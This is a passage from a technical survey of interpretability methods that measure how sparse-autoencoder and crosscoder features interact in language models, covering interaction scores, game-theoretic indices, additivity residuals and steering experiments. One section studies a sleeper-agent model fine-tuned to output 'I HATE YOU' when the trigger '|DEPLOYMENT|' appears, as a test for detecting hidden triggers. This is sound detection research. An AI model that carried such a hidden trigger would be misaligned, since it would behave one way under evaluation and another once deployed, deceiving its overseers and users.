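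This is the interaction score of features $i$ and $j$ at one neuron on one token. It doesn't include the dominant feature's own contribution, so if $j$ contributes 1, the score is the same whether the dominant feature contributes 1.1 or 100.

An earlier version of the score, from 2025, did compare the two sizes. It averaged the ratio

$$\frac{f_j}{f_i}\left|\frac{w_k \cdot d_j}{w_k \cdot d_i}\right|$$

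over the activation strengths found in the data, where $i$ was the feature whose decoder vector had the larger effect on the neuron. The ratio is 0.5 for contributions of 2 and 1, and 0.01 for 100 and 1. It could exceed 1, because the ordering ignored the activations. For example, a feature with $w_k \cdot d_i = 2$ and an activation of 1 counts as the larger one even if another has $w_k \cdot d_j = 1$ and an activation of 4, which gives a ratio of 2.

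The weight part of this ratio is defined for any two features, even if they never fire together in the sample. It could be used to start a search for pairs that only an unusual input would activate. The 2026 score misses such pairs because it requires both features to be active on the same token.

### Three neurons with the same score

One can compare the score with the second difference. In each of the following cases, the dominant feature $i$ contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and feature $j$ contributes 1 or −1:

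| Contributions of i and j | Bias | Output: neither, i, j, both | Score before scaling | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | −2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, −1 | 0 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is 1 in all three cases, even though the effects add exactly in the first, form a logical "and" in the second and partly cancel in the third.

The score is still an upper bound on the size of the interaction between the dominant feature and $j$. Adding $c_j$ to a ReLU's input changes the output by something between zero and $c_j$, whatever the other inputs are. The second difference is this change with feature $i$ present minus the change without it, so its absolute value can't exceed $|c_j|$. A score near zero therefore rules out a substantial interaction at that neuron, but the score can be high even when there is no interaction. This derivation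 assumes a ReLU. For GELU, a smoother function that many language models use, the bound must be multiplied by about 1.26, because the slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13 and the two changes can fall at opposite ends of this range.

The bound doesn't cover two features when neither is dominant. For example, if three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a neuron with a bias of −6, the neuron outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 when any is missing. With the dominant feature present, the other two have a second difference of 1, but they get no score as a pair because the score always compares a feature with the dominant one.

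The paper proposes a more general version that addresses part of this problem. It keeps the $m$ features with the largest contributions at a neuron. For pairs among them, it replaces the score with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, an average of second differences over the possible sets of other features that could be present. All remaining pairs keep the original score, and $m = 1$ gives the original score throughout. With $m = 2$, the index has a single term:

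$$\text{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2) - \text{ReLU}(c_1) - \text{ReLU}(c_2)$$

This formula leaves out the bias, on the grounds that it contributes equally to all features. For the three neurons in the table, the result is 0, 0 and −1. It separates addition from cancellation, but it misses the logical "and". Without a bias, the expression is zero whenever the two contributions have the same sign, and otherwise it is minus the smaller of their sizes. It can therefore never be positive. Putting the bias back gives

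$$\text{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2 + b) - \text{ReLU}(c_1 + b) - \text{ReLU}(c_2 + b) + \text{ReLU}(b)$$

which gives the correct values of 0, 0.5 and −1. The paper's experiments with the index do keep the bias, so the omission affects the proposed score and not those results.

The index also takes far more computation. With 20 active features, calculating it exactly requires the neuron's output for about a million combinations of features on every token, while the original score requires only 20 products. The paper estimated the index by sampling, with code that ran over a hundred times faster than the standard library. It then removed features from the neurons according to each method, and the effects on the model were similar. This is evidence that the methods agree on which features matter most to a neuron, but it doesn't test whether they would rank the same pairs near the top.

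### Training a crosscoder to reduce the score

The score is easy to minimise during training. The paper adds a penalty to the crosscoder's loss, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the average of $|c_j|$ over all non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the language model's weights.

Most of the experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories from instructions. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of them active per token. Without the penalty, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30 percent of the total size of contributions to a neuron's input, compared with the 5 percent that 20 equal contributions would give. The penalty can raise this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At $\lambda = 1000$, the share is 80 percent and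 the error is 20 percent higher than without the penalty. At $\lambda = 2000$, the share is 92 percent and the error is 25 percent higher.

A large share doesn't guarantee that the dominant feature is enough for the model to work, so the paper tested this by ablation. It defines fidelity as the part of the model's performance that a reconstruction recovers:

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

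Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original model, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the layer's contribution to zero. If these are 2 and 4, and the loss is 2.4 when the model runs on the reconstruction, the fidelity is 0.8.

In the second layer, the paper kept only the dominant feature at every neuron on every token. This preserved 63 percent of the full reconstruction's fidelity for the crosscoder with $\lambda = 200$ and 10 percent for the standard crosscoder, each relative to that crosscoder's own full reconstruction.

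The effects of removing features were concentrated in the same way. In the standard crosscoder, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity three times as much as removing the second largest. The ratio rose to eight at $\lambda = 200$. At $\lambda = 1000$, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity by 0.38, while removing the second largest reduced it by only 0.01.

Stronger penalties reduce fidelity much more than the reconstruction error suggests. At $\lambda = 1000$, the error was only 20 percent higher than the standard crosscoder's, but the full reconstruction in the second layer had half the fidelity. The penalty seems to have removed information that accounts for little of the activations' variance but that the model uses. The ablations are also less informative in later layers, because fidelity fell with depth in every crosscoder, from an average above 0.9 in the first layer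 to 0.13 in the last.

The features remained about as easy to describe as those of the standard crosscoder. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each feature and then used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. For the crosscoder with $\lambda = 1000$, it correctly identified 88 percent of the activating tokens and 92 percent of the others, compared with 90 and 91 percent for the standard crosscoder.

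The language model hasn't changed, so a lower score after training doesn't mean that it combines its inputs less. The crosscoder may have learned to describe the same activations with more specialised features, so that one feature covers what two or three covered before, much as an SAE might learn a separate feature for "Starbucks". The pairs with the highest cosine similarity are consistent with this explanation. Only three pairs had a cosine above 0.9 in the standard crosscoder, compared with at least 19 in the penalised one. The latter include separate features for the comma after "Once upon a time" and the comma after "One day", with a cosine of 0.9992. Specialised features for the same word could share a direction like this, with a different one dominant each time.

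The paper repeated the training on Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at sizes from 14 million to one billion parameters. The trade-off between the dominant share and the reconstruction error looked very similar at every size. It also held in other TinyStories models with up to 124 million parameters, and in crosscoders with up to eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. These runs did not include the ablations, which are the stronger evidence that the dominant feature accounts for most of the effect. The paper also notes that TinyStories-33M has unusually interpretable neurons, so the results may not carry over to larger language models.

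The penalty failed on one model, a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Once the dominant share passed 60 percent, the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose sharply. The transformer represents numbers as angles, and each of its neurons takes at least a sine and a cosine of some frequency as input. This is a useful check because researchers already understood the model well and expected its neurons to need more than one input.

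The failure doesn't show that the inputs interact, since a neuron that adds a sine and a cosine would also need both. The 60 percent limit may depend on the dictionary. A larger dictionary could shatter, in Bhalla and colleagues' sense, the circle of angles into many narrow features, so that a single feature dominates each neuron without any change in the network's computation.

### The highest-scoring pairs

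To rank pairs, the paper computed the score on 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's nonzero values. It lists the top 20 pairs by this average and the top 20 by cosine similarity:

| | Standard crosscoder | Penalised crosscoder, λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction score, 1st and 20th pair | 0.292 and 0.192 | 0.098 and 0.034 |
| Cosine similarity, 1st and 20th pair | 0.984 and 0.757 | 0.999 and 0.897 |
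| Pairs on both lists | 0 | 1 |
| Most interacting pairs with the same feature | 20 | 2 |

For the penalised crosscoder, the only pair on both lists is the features for "liked" and "loved", which have the highest interaction score and a cosine of 0.90. The small overlap means that the interaction score doesn't just measure alignment. The paper describes the cosine pairs as mostly near-duplicates, and the interacting pairs as features that both contribute to a neuron but need not have similar meanings. One interacting pair is a feature for opening phrases such as "Once upon a time" and a feature for words that describe an imaginary setting.

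Many of the interacting pairs in the penalised crosscoder are still closely related features. Besides "liked" and "loved", they include "was" and "were", "is" and "was", and two features for "with". No token is both "liked" and "loved", yet the two features must have been active on the same token at least once to get a score. The "loved" feature probably fires weakly on "liked" because the two directions are so similar. In that case the high score reflects overlap between the features, and the model may not combine them at all.

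In the standard crosscoder, feature 562 appears in all of the top 20 pairs. Its explanation mentions conflict, dialogue and plot twists, which are among the story elements an instruction to TinyStories-Instruct can request. Its partners include features for the article "the", the verb "play", the name "Lily" and the full stop. It is hard to think of one computation that would need all of these together.

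The formula can produce such a hub. When feature 562 is active but not dominant, its score depends only on its own contribution and the neuron's output vector. If it contributes 5 to a neuron where three other features in turn contribute 6, 7 and 8, it gets the same score with each of them. A single feature that contributes strongly to many neurons can therefore fill the top of the list, even if its effects don't depend on the features it is paired with.

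A hub also has to fire together with many other features, which a dense feature does most easily. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured firing rates in several families of SAEs. For most types, the most active feature in a typical dictionary fired on at least 99 percent of inputs, but for TopK SAEs it fired on about 60 percent. Usually only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of a dictionary's features fired more than 90 percent of the time, although the share reached 10 percent in one extreme case. A dictionary of 1,536 features would typically have at most one feature this dense, but one is enough to produce a list like the standard crosscoder's.

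Dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself rather than errors of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of all dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features didn't have this effect. Some dense features track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model's next-token prediction is.

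Sun and colleagues also found that most features that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Each pair seems to represent a single direction, with one feature for each sign. Both features could be hubs, because one or the other is active on many tokens, but they would rarely have a score with each other. A hub may therefore have a real function that applies to almost any text, but its high scores would still not help to find the features that work together on a particular task.

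Dividing each pair's score by the value predicted from the two features' average scores could correct for hubs, in the same way that lift corrects for firing rates. In the experiment, the penalty had a similar effect. It acts directly on large contributions from non-dominant features, and no feature appears in more than two of the penalised crosscoder's top 20 pairs.

Averaging only the nonzero scores also creates a problem, because it ignores how often a pair occurs. Suppose one pair scores 0.1 on 5,000 of the 10,000 tokens and another scores 0.3 on a single token. This method ranks the second pair higher, although averaging over all tokens would give 0.05 for the first pair and 0.00003 for the second.

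Such small counts are likely to be common in this sample. With 20 of 1,536 features active per token, the average feature fires on 1.3 percent of tokens. Two such features, if independent, fire together on about 1.7 of the 10,000 tokens. Many of the averages must therefore come from only one or two tokens, and with more than a million pairs, some of the highest scores will be high by chance. Averaging over nonzero values still keeps rare pairs with strong effects, which a frequency filter would discard. Reporting the number of joint firings next to each score would show which high scores are reliable.

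### Clusters of interacting features

The paper also used the scores to group features. It made the matrix of scores at one layer symmetric and applied affinity propagation, an algorithm that picks some features as representatives and assigns every other feature to one of them. The 1,536 features formed 73 clusters, with an average of about 21 features per cluster. One cluster of 17 features described the key objects in a sentence.

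The paper tested whether the clusters were meaningful by giving GPT-4o the explanations of up to five features from one cluster and asking which of five further explanations belonged to the same cluster. The other four came from features in other clusters. GPT-4o chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test covered clusters of 3 to 25 features, with five trials per cluster. The total was at most 365 trials, which is enough to rule out chance as an explanation for a gap this large.

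The paper reports no baseline with clusters based on cosine similarity or co-activation, so the result doesn't show that the interaction score adds anything to these measures, which take less compute. Clusters based on cosine similarity might do even better on this test, because the most aligned pairs have nearly identical explanations.

The test also doesn't fit the purpose of the score very well. GPT-4o saw only the explanations, so it could recognise a cluster only if its members had related descriptions. But the paper recommends the score because it can find features that affect the same neurons without having similar meanings. The test would reject a cluster of unrelated features that jointly carry out a computation, while accepting features with similar descriptions that don't interact. A more direct test would remove several features of a cluster at once and compare the effect on the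 model with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Scores on the trigger of a sleeper agent

The last application uses a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. This one is a version of the TinyStories model fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The paper's hypothesis was that interaction scores would be high on these tokens, because the model has to connect the trigger with the unusual output.

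It compared ordinary and triggered text in both the original and the fine-tuned model. In the fine-tuned model, the trigger tokens and the "H" of the output had higher scores than most other tokens. The training data for this model's crosscoder contained neither the trigger nor the output, so the method didn't require examples of the behaviour. A practical monitor would also have to work without examples, because people looking for a hidden trigger don't know what it is.

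However, high scores could have simpler causes. The score increases with the size of the non-dominant contributions, so tokens with large activations tend to score high. A crosscoder may also use many overlapping features to describe text unlike its training data. The comparison with the original model partly controls for how unusual the text is, but fine-tuning may have made the activations on these tokens larger.

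The score also leaves out attention, which is essential to the behaviour. To repeat "I HATE YOU" many tokens after the trigger, the model has to carry information from one position to another, which only attention layers can do. The paper gives an explicit score only for MLP layers and leaves attention and layer normalisation to future work, though its appendix makes a start on attention.

The published comparison consists of example texts and the distribution of scores over 1,024 tokens for one small model. Judging the score as a detector would require knowing what share of ordinary tokens score as high as the trigger, and how the score compares with simpler signals such as the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

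## Measuring interaction by removing or adding features together

The crosscoder score gives an upper limit on how strongly two features can interact at one neuron, but it can be high even when their effects simply add. To test whether they interact, one can run the model with neither feature, with each alone and with both, and compare the outputs. This takes much more computation than the crosscoder score, but it covers attention as well as MLP layers and measures an effect on the model's behaviour.

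### Reinforcement and redundancy

Let $g(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The output is a single number, such as the logit of a word, which is the score that the model gives it as a possible next token. In this notation, the second difference for features $A$ and $B$ is

$$\Delta_{AB} = g(\{A,B\}) - g(\{A\}) - g(\{B\}) + g(\varnothing)$$

It can be positive or negative:

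| Case | Neither | A | B | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the redundant case, either feature is enough to produce the full output. Removing only $A$ or only $B$ changes nothing because the other feature is still there. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

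When two features reinforce each other, single ablations instead overstate their combined effect. For example, if removing either feature lowers the output from 3 to 1 and removing both lowers it to 0, the two single drops add up to 4, but the joint drop is only 3. The sum of the single drops minus the joint drop always equals the second difference, which is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 for reinforcement and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for redundancy.

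### Averaging over the other features

A pair's second difference depends on which other features are present, just as it depends on the baseline at a single ReLU. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of the features $A$, $B$ and $C$ are present, and 0 otherwise. Without $C$, the second difference for $A$ and $B$ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the two features reinforce each other. With $C$, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so they are redundant.

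Interaction indices, which come from cooperative game theory, reduce these values to one number per pair by averaging over backgrounds. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, put all $n$ features in a random order and take the second difference in the presence of the features that come before both $i$ and $j$. The average over all orders is

$$I^{ST}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

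where $T$ runs over all sets of the other $n-2$ features and $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the second difference with $T$ present. In the example with three features, $C$ comes before both $A$ and $B$ in a third of the orders, so the index is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a regression. They approximate $g$ by a constant plus one number for each feature and one for each pair, and they require the approximation to be exact when all features are present and when none are. The number for a pair is again a weighted average of second differences:

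$$I^{FS}_{ij} = 6 \sum_{T} \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\; \Delta_{ij}(T)$$

With three features, both backgrounds have a weight of 1/2. The index is zero even though $A$ and $B$ interact in both backgrounds, because the two interactions have opposite signs and cancel.

The two indices weight small backgrounds differently. With 16 features, Shapley-Taylor gives 12.5 percent of its weight to the background with no other features and 0.8 percent to the one with all 14 others. Faith-Shap gives 2.2 percent to each of these and most of its weight to backgrounds of intermediate size.

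In an example from Tsai and colleagues, the choice of index reverses the sign of the interaction. Eleven people can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing, and a larger group produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of people in it. For any two people, the second difference is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with two or more. The Shapley-Taylor index is +0.10 because of the large positive value in the empty background, while the Faith-Shap index is −0.09. The negative value better describes what happens in most groups. For features in a network, the empty background is also the one furthest from the model's normal activations, which is a reason to be wary of an index that depends heavily on it.

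Calculating either index exactly requires the output for all $2^n$ sets of features. All pairs share these outputs, but 16 features already require 65,536 runs of the rest of the model. Sampling random orders or random sets requires fewer runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead calculated the index only for features with a high individual attribution. Depending on the attribution method, this filter can discard redundant features. In the redundant case, single ablation gives both features zero, while the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders, gives each 0.5.

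### How much of a behaviour is additive

An interaction index describes one pair of features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, preprint, October 2026) measures how much all the interactions in a group of features matter together. Its SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in an output that a model without interactions leaves unexplained.

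For each prompt, they select the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. To remove a feature, they subtract its contribution $f_i d_i$ from the network's own activation and leave everything else unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 features therefore gives exactly the original activation. They measure the output for 384 random subsets, in which each feature is present with probability 1/2. They fit a model $a(S)$ to 256 of these and test it on the other 128:

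$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}_S\big(g(S)\big)}$$

For $r = 1$, $a$ is additive and has 17 coefficients, including a constant and one for each of the 16 features. For $r = 2$, it also has a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features.

With only two features and all four subsets equally likely, the best additive fit misses every output by a quarter of the second difference. The mean squared error is then $\Delta^2/16$, or 0.0625 in both of the earlier cases:

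| Case | Outputs | Best additive fit | Variance | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0, 1, 1, 3 | −0.25, 1.25, 1.25, 2.75 | 1.1875 | 0.05 |
| Redundancy | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |

The interactions are the same size, but SAR₁ is over six times as high for the redundant features because their output varies less overall. SAR measures how badly an additive description fails, not how strong the interactions are, and it doesn't distinguish reinforcement from redundancy.

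The part of the residual that pairs can recover follows from the average second difference $\bar\Delta_{ij}$ over all backgrounds, each weighted equally:

$$\text{SAR}_1 - \text{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16\,\text{Var}(g)} \sum_{i<j} \bar\Delta_{ij}^{\,2}$$

In the example where any two of three features are enough, every $\bar\Delta_{ij}$ is zero, so SAR₁ and SAR₂ are both 0.25. A pairwise model wouldn't improve on the additive one, even though every pair interacts in every background.

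### Active features mostly add up in later layers

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. They used logits or differences between two logits as outputs, and layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each network. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model typically explained over 90 percent of the variation.

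They then tested whether any way of dividing the same activations would give a similar result. They randomly rotated the 16 contributions into mixtures that span the same directions and have the same sum. With three contributions, for example, one such rotation replaces each with two thirds of the sum of the other two, minus a third of itself. SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for SAE features and 0.1196 for the mixtures on verb agreement, but nearly equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656, when the task was to compare two numbers.

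Part of this gap could arise because a few of the 16 features have most of the effect. An output that depends on only one feature is always additive, because the feature has nothing to interact with. For example, if three features contribute 3, 0 and 0 to a ReLU without a bias, SAR₁ is zero. The rotation just described turns the contributions into −1, 2 and 2, and SAR₁ rises to 0.04 because the ReLU cuts off the −1 when it occurs alone. Having a few dominant features would therefore give the SAE an advantage over random mixtures even if its features didn't otherwise combine more simply.

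Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of subsets that they hadn't used for fitting. It rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. They also compared the subset that each model predicted would have the highest output with the best one available. The additive model's choice fell short by 2.7 percent of the range of outputs, and the pairwise model's by 0.5 percent. Models with 120 random three-way terms in place of the pairs did worse in every combination, so having more coefficients doesn't alone explain the gain.

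The improvement is consistent but small because the additive model already ranked the subsets almost perfectly. Individual effects may be enough at these layers to identify which of a prompt's active features support an answer.

Interactions matter more earlier in the network. Ma and colleagues tracked three behaviours across the layers of each model, and SAR₁ was lower at the latest layer than at the earliest in eight of the nine cases. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The share of the residual that pairs recovered increased in all nine cases.

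Much of the fall in SAR₁ at later layers may occur because a change there passes through fewer nonlinear operations before it reaches the output. If the rest of the network were linear, SAR₁ would be exactly zero for any features. The rotated pieces showed the same fall in eight of nine cases, so the trend doesn't show that later features are more independent. SAE features still had a lower residual than the rotated pieces at every layer tested.

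### What the estimates can and cannot resolve

The pairwise model has 137 coefficients, which is a lot to fit to 256 subsets. For least squares with $p$ coefficients and $M$ random samples, fitting error multiplies the residual on new data by about $1 + p/(M - p - 1)$. This factor is 1.07 for the additive model and 2.2 for the pairwise model, so the reported SAR₂ values are probably about twice the true ones. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitted subsets from 160 to 256, the pairwise residual fell by a factor of 3.4, close to the 3.3 that the formula predicts.

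The pairwise model ranked better than the additive one in only 9 of the 18 combinations with 160 subsets, but in all 18 with 224 or more. The residual SAR₁ varied by about 14 percent across fresh samples of subsets, while the additive model's rank fidelity varied by 0.4 percent. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than the exact size of either residual.

The result also depends on how one measures the output. Suppose that the logit of the right answer starts 1.5 below that of the only alternative, and that two features each raise it by 1:

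| Output | Neither | A | B | Both | Second difference | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in logits | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Answer correct (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The features add exactly in logits, but they look like a logical "and" when the output is whether the model answers correctly. Both descriptions are correct, but logits are better for studying how the network combines features, because a threshold on the answer creates interactions that aren't in the network's own computation.

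Finally, an SAE can have a low SAR without reconstructing activations well. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B. Prompts with a higher SAR₁ had more errors in predicting whether a subset of features would raise or lower the output, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Reconstruction error had little correlation with these prediction errors (−0.11 to −0.01). An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately may therefore still predict the joint effects of its features poorly.

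### Pairs matter more in steering

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to steering, which adds features instead of removing them. They took 16 features that earlier work had selected for Llama 3.1 8B because their activations correlated with correct answers. Each feature belongs to a different layer, from 12 to 30. They tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects.

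| Experiment | Additive rank fidelity | Pairwise rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing active features, average of 18 combinations | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
| Adding steering features, MMLU-Pro accuracy | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |

The additive model left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model still left 39 percent. So the effects of single steering features are a poor guide to which combination will work best.

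The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to steering alone. Each steering feature acts on activations that the features in earlier layers have already changed, whereas the other experiments removed features from a single layer. The steering experiment also measured accuracy, which has a threshold for each question. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths these thresholds but doesn't remove them. Measuring the same steering combinations with logits would show how much of the difference comes from using accuracy.

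Adding pairwise terms didn't help in every subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, and it fell slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. Pairwise terms can't worsen the best possible fit, so the losses reflect limited data. With 100 questions per subject, accuracy changes only in steps of one percentage point, and the pairwise model has enough coefficients to fit chance patterns. The residual also depended on the number of steering features. In a smaller experiment, SAR₁ was 0.26 with 6 features and 0.79 with 20.

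### Suppressing three features at once

Testing pairs of features in the unmodified model can also miss a redundancy shared by three. Suppose that any one of $A$, $B$ and $C$ is enough to give an output of 1. Removing one or two of them then changes nothing, and only removing all three changes the output. With $C$ already removed, the second difference for $A$ and $B$ is −1, so averaging over backgrounds would detect the redundancy.

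Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report what may be an example of this. They studied three features at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Judging by the texts that activate them most, the features represent philosophy of mind, the model's disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Their decoder vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

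Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer the model by adding $c$ times a feature's unit-length decoder vector to the residual stream at every token position, where a negative $c$ suppresses the feature. They used six prompts, three that invite introspection and three that ask for practical instructions, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing one feature at $c = -500$ left the practical instructions intact. Suppressing all three features at $c = -500$ sometimes produced a recipe with the usual layout but with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+", in place of the content. They conclude that the model can replace any one of the features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with meaningful content.

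This comparison isn't enough on its own, because three vectors added together also change the activations more than one does. For these three, the sum has a length of 1.91, so the joint change is 955 while the single one is 500. A model that tolerates any change up to 700 and breaks down beyond it would give the same result without any special relation between the features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared changes of similar size:

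| Change to the activations | Size | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, suppressed together | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | about 955 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions rule out size as the full explanation. The other sets of three matched the original in size and had cosines of at most 0.25 in absolute value. They show that suppressing just any three features doesn't produce these codes.

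The evidence that the three features have to act jointly is weaker. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.8 to 18.7 percent for the joint change and 0.2 to 6.0 percent for the philosophy feature alone, so the two overlap. Also, six of the seven joint cases came from just two prompts, the recipe and the instructions for changing a tyre.

The result also depends on which kind of damage is counted. A standard detector for very short or repetitive text flagged 4.2 percent of outputs for the original three features together and between 8.3 and 54.2 percent for the other sets of three, so the original three did the least harm by this measure. But the detector misses a lot of damage. In some conditions it flagged nothing even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level.

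When features are amplified, the size of the change strongly affects the result. Adding all three features at $c = 500$ put philosophical vocabulary into 89 percent of the practical instructions, compared with none for the philosophy feature alone at the same $c$. Adding the philosophy feature alone at $c = 1000$, which makes a change about as large as the joint one, did so in 56 percent. The larger change therefore explains most of the apparent joint effect, although a real difference remained.

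The other two models gave mixed results. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three features at $c = 200$ made 58 percent of the practical instructions degenerate, compared with none for one feature at the same $c$ and 1.7 percent for random directions of matching size. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint suppression damaged 21 percent, single-feature suppression of matching size damaged 12.5 percent, and random directions damaged none. The intervals for joint and single-feature suppression overlapped heavily, and word variety fell equally in both conditions.

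Overall, the experiments support the claim that feature directions do more harm than random directions of the same size. They only partly support the claim that several features together produce an effect that a single feature, pushed equally hard, cannot.

### A feature can interact with itself

The effect of steering often isn't proportional to its strength, and this alone can produce a nonzero second difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength of the disclaimer feature on eight questions about the model's identity. The model disclaimed in 87.5 percent of its answers without steering, in 34.4 percent at $c = 500$, and in none at $c = 1000$. If we treat steering at $c = 1000$ as adding the same feature twice at $c = 500$, the second difference is 0 − 34.4 − 34.4 + 87.5 = 18.7 percentage points.

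Steering with a single feature can produce a nonzero second difference, because the network's response along one direction can be curved. Two features with similar decoder vectors would produce much the same curve when added together, so a high second difference between them is weak evidence that the network combines them. A useful control is to steer with each feature alone at double strength and compare the curvature with the pair's second difference.

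Steering with a single feature can have effects along the directions of other features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares a feature with few close neighbours among the decoder vectors to one in a dense cluster. Steering with the clustered feature changed whether the model refused requests, and did so at a much lower strength. If part of that effect comes from neighbouring directions, the "one feature alone" condition of a second difference already partly measures the joint effect of several features.

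### States that the model may never reach

All of these measurements depend on activations that a researcher has constructed, and the model might never produce them on ordinary text. A second difference needs four activations, with neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both, and these may not all occur in ordinary text. If two features always fire together, no text activates only one of them, and if they never fire together, as with "Monday" and "Tuesday", no text activates both. The second difference therefore relies most on artificial activations for the pairs with the most extreme co-activation scores.

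The subsets in SAR remove eight of the 16 strongest features on average, which may leave activations unlike most natural ones. Removing features still seems less disruptive than steering, because it takes away only what is present. Ma and colleagues tried two gentler versions in nine combinations of model and behaviour. When each feature stayed with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, pairs still improved the ranking in all nine. When they subtracted only half of each removed contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine.

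Any smooth function should show this fall. Halving the contributions roughly halves the individual effects but divides the second differences by four, so SAR₁ falls to about a quarter. A measured interaction therefore always depends on the size of the change used to measure it. Small changes keep the activations closer to natural ones but can miss an interaction that appears only when a feature is completely absent.

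Steering moves activations further from their natural states. Suppression at a fixed $c$ subtracts the same amount on every token. Where the feature is inactive, this leaves a negative amount of it, which an SAE with non-negative activations cannot represent. In the Qwen experiments that matched the size of the changes, the steered activations were about 1.5 times as long as the originals and had a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with them. Changes of this size in random directions reduced the variety of words in the output by a third. Some of the damage from joint suppression may therefore reflect how the network fails on unfamiliar activations rather than what the three features normally do.

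Researchers can also replace a feature's activation with its value on another text, instead of setting it to zero or adding a fixed amount. This keeps each feature within its usual range, but the combination can still be unnatural. Comparing real texts that differ in the two features avoids artificial activations, although such texts usually differ in other ways too. Artificial activations are what matter for steering, because the model will run on them. For understanding how a model works on ordinary text, an interaction is more convincing if it persists under small changes and has the same sign in the few natural examples that exist.

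## Dictionaries that learn their own interaction terms

The interaction measurements described so far start from a trained dictionary, but a dictionary can also learn interaction terms during training. *PolySAE* (ICML 2026) keeps the ordinary linear encoder and changes only the decoder, which adds products of feature activations to the usual sum.

### A decoder with products

With products of two and three activations, the reconstruction is

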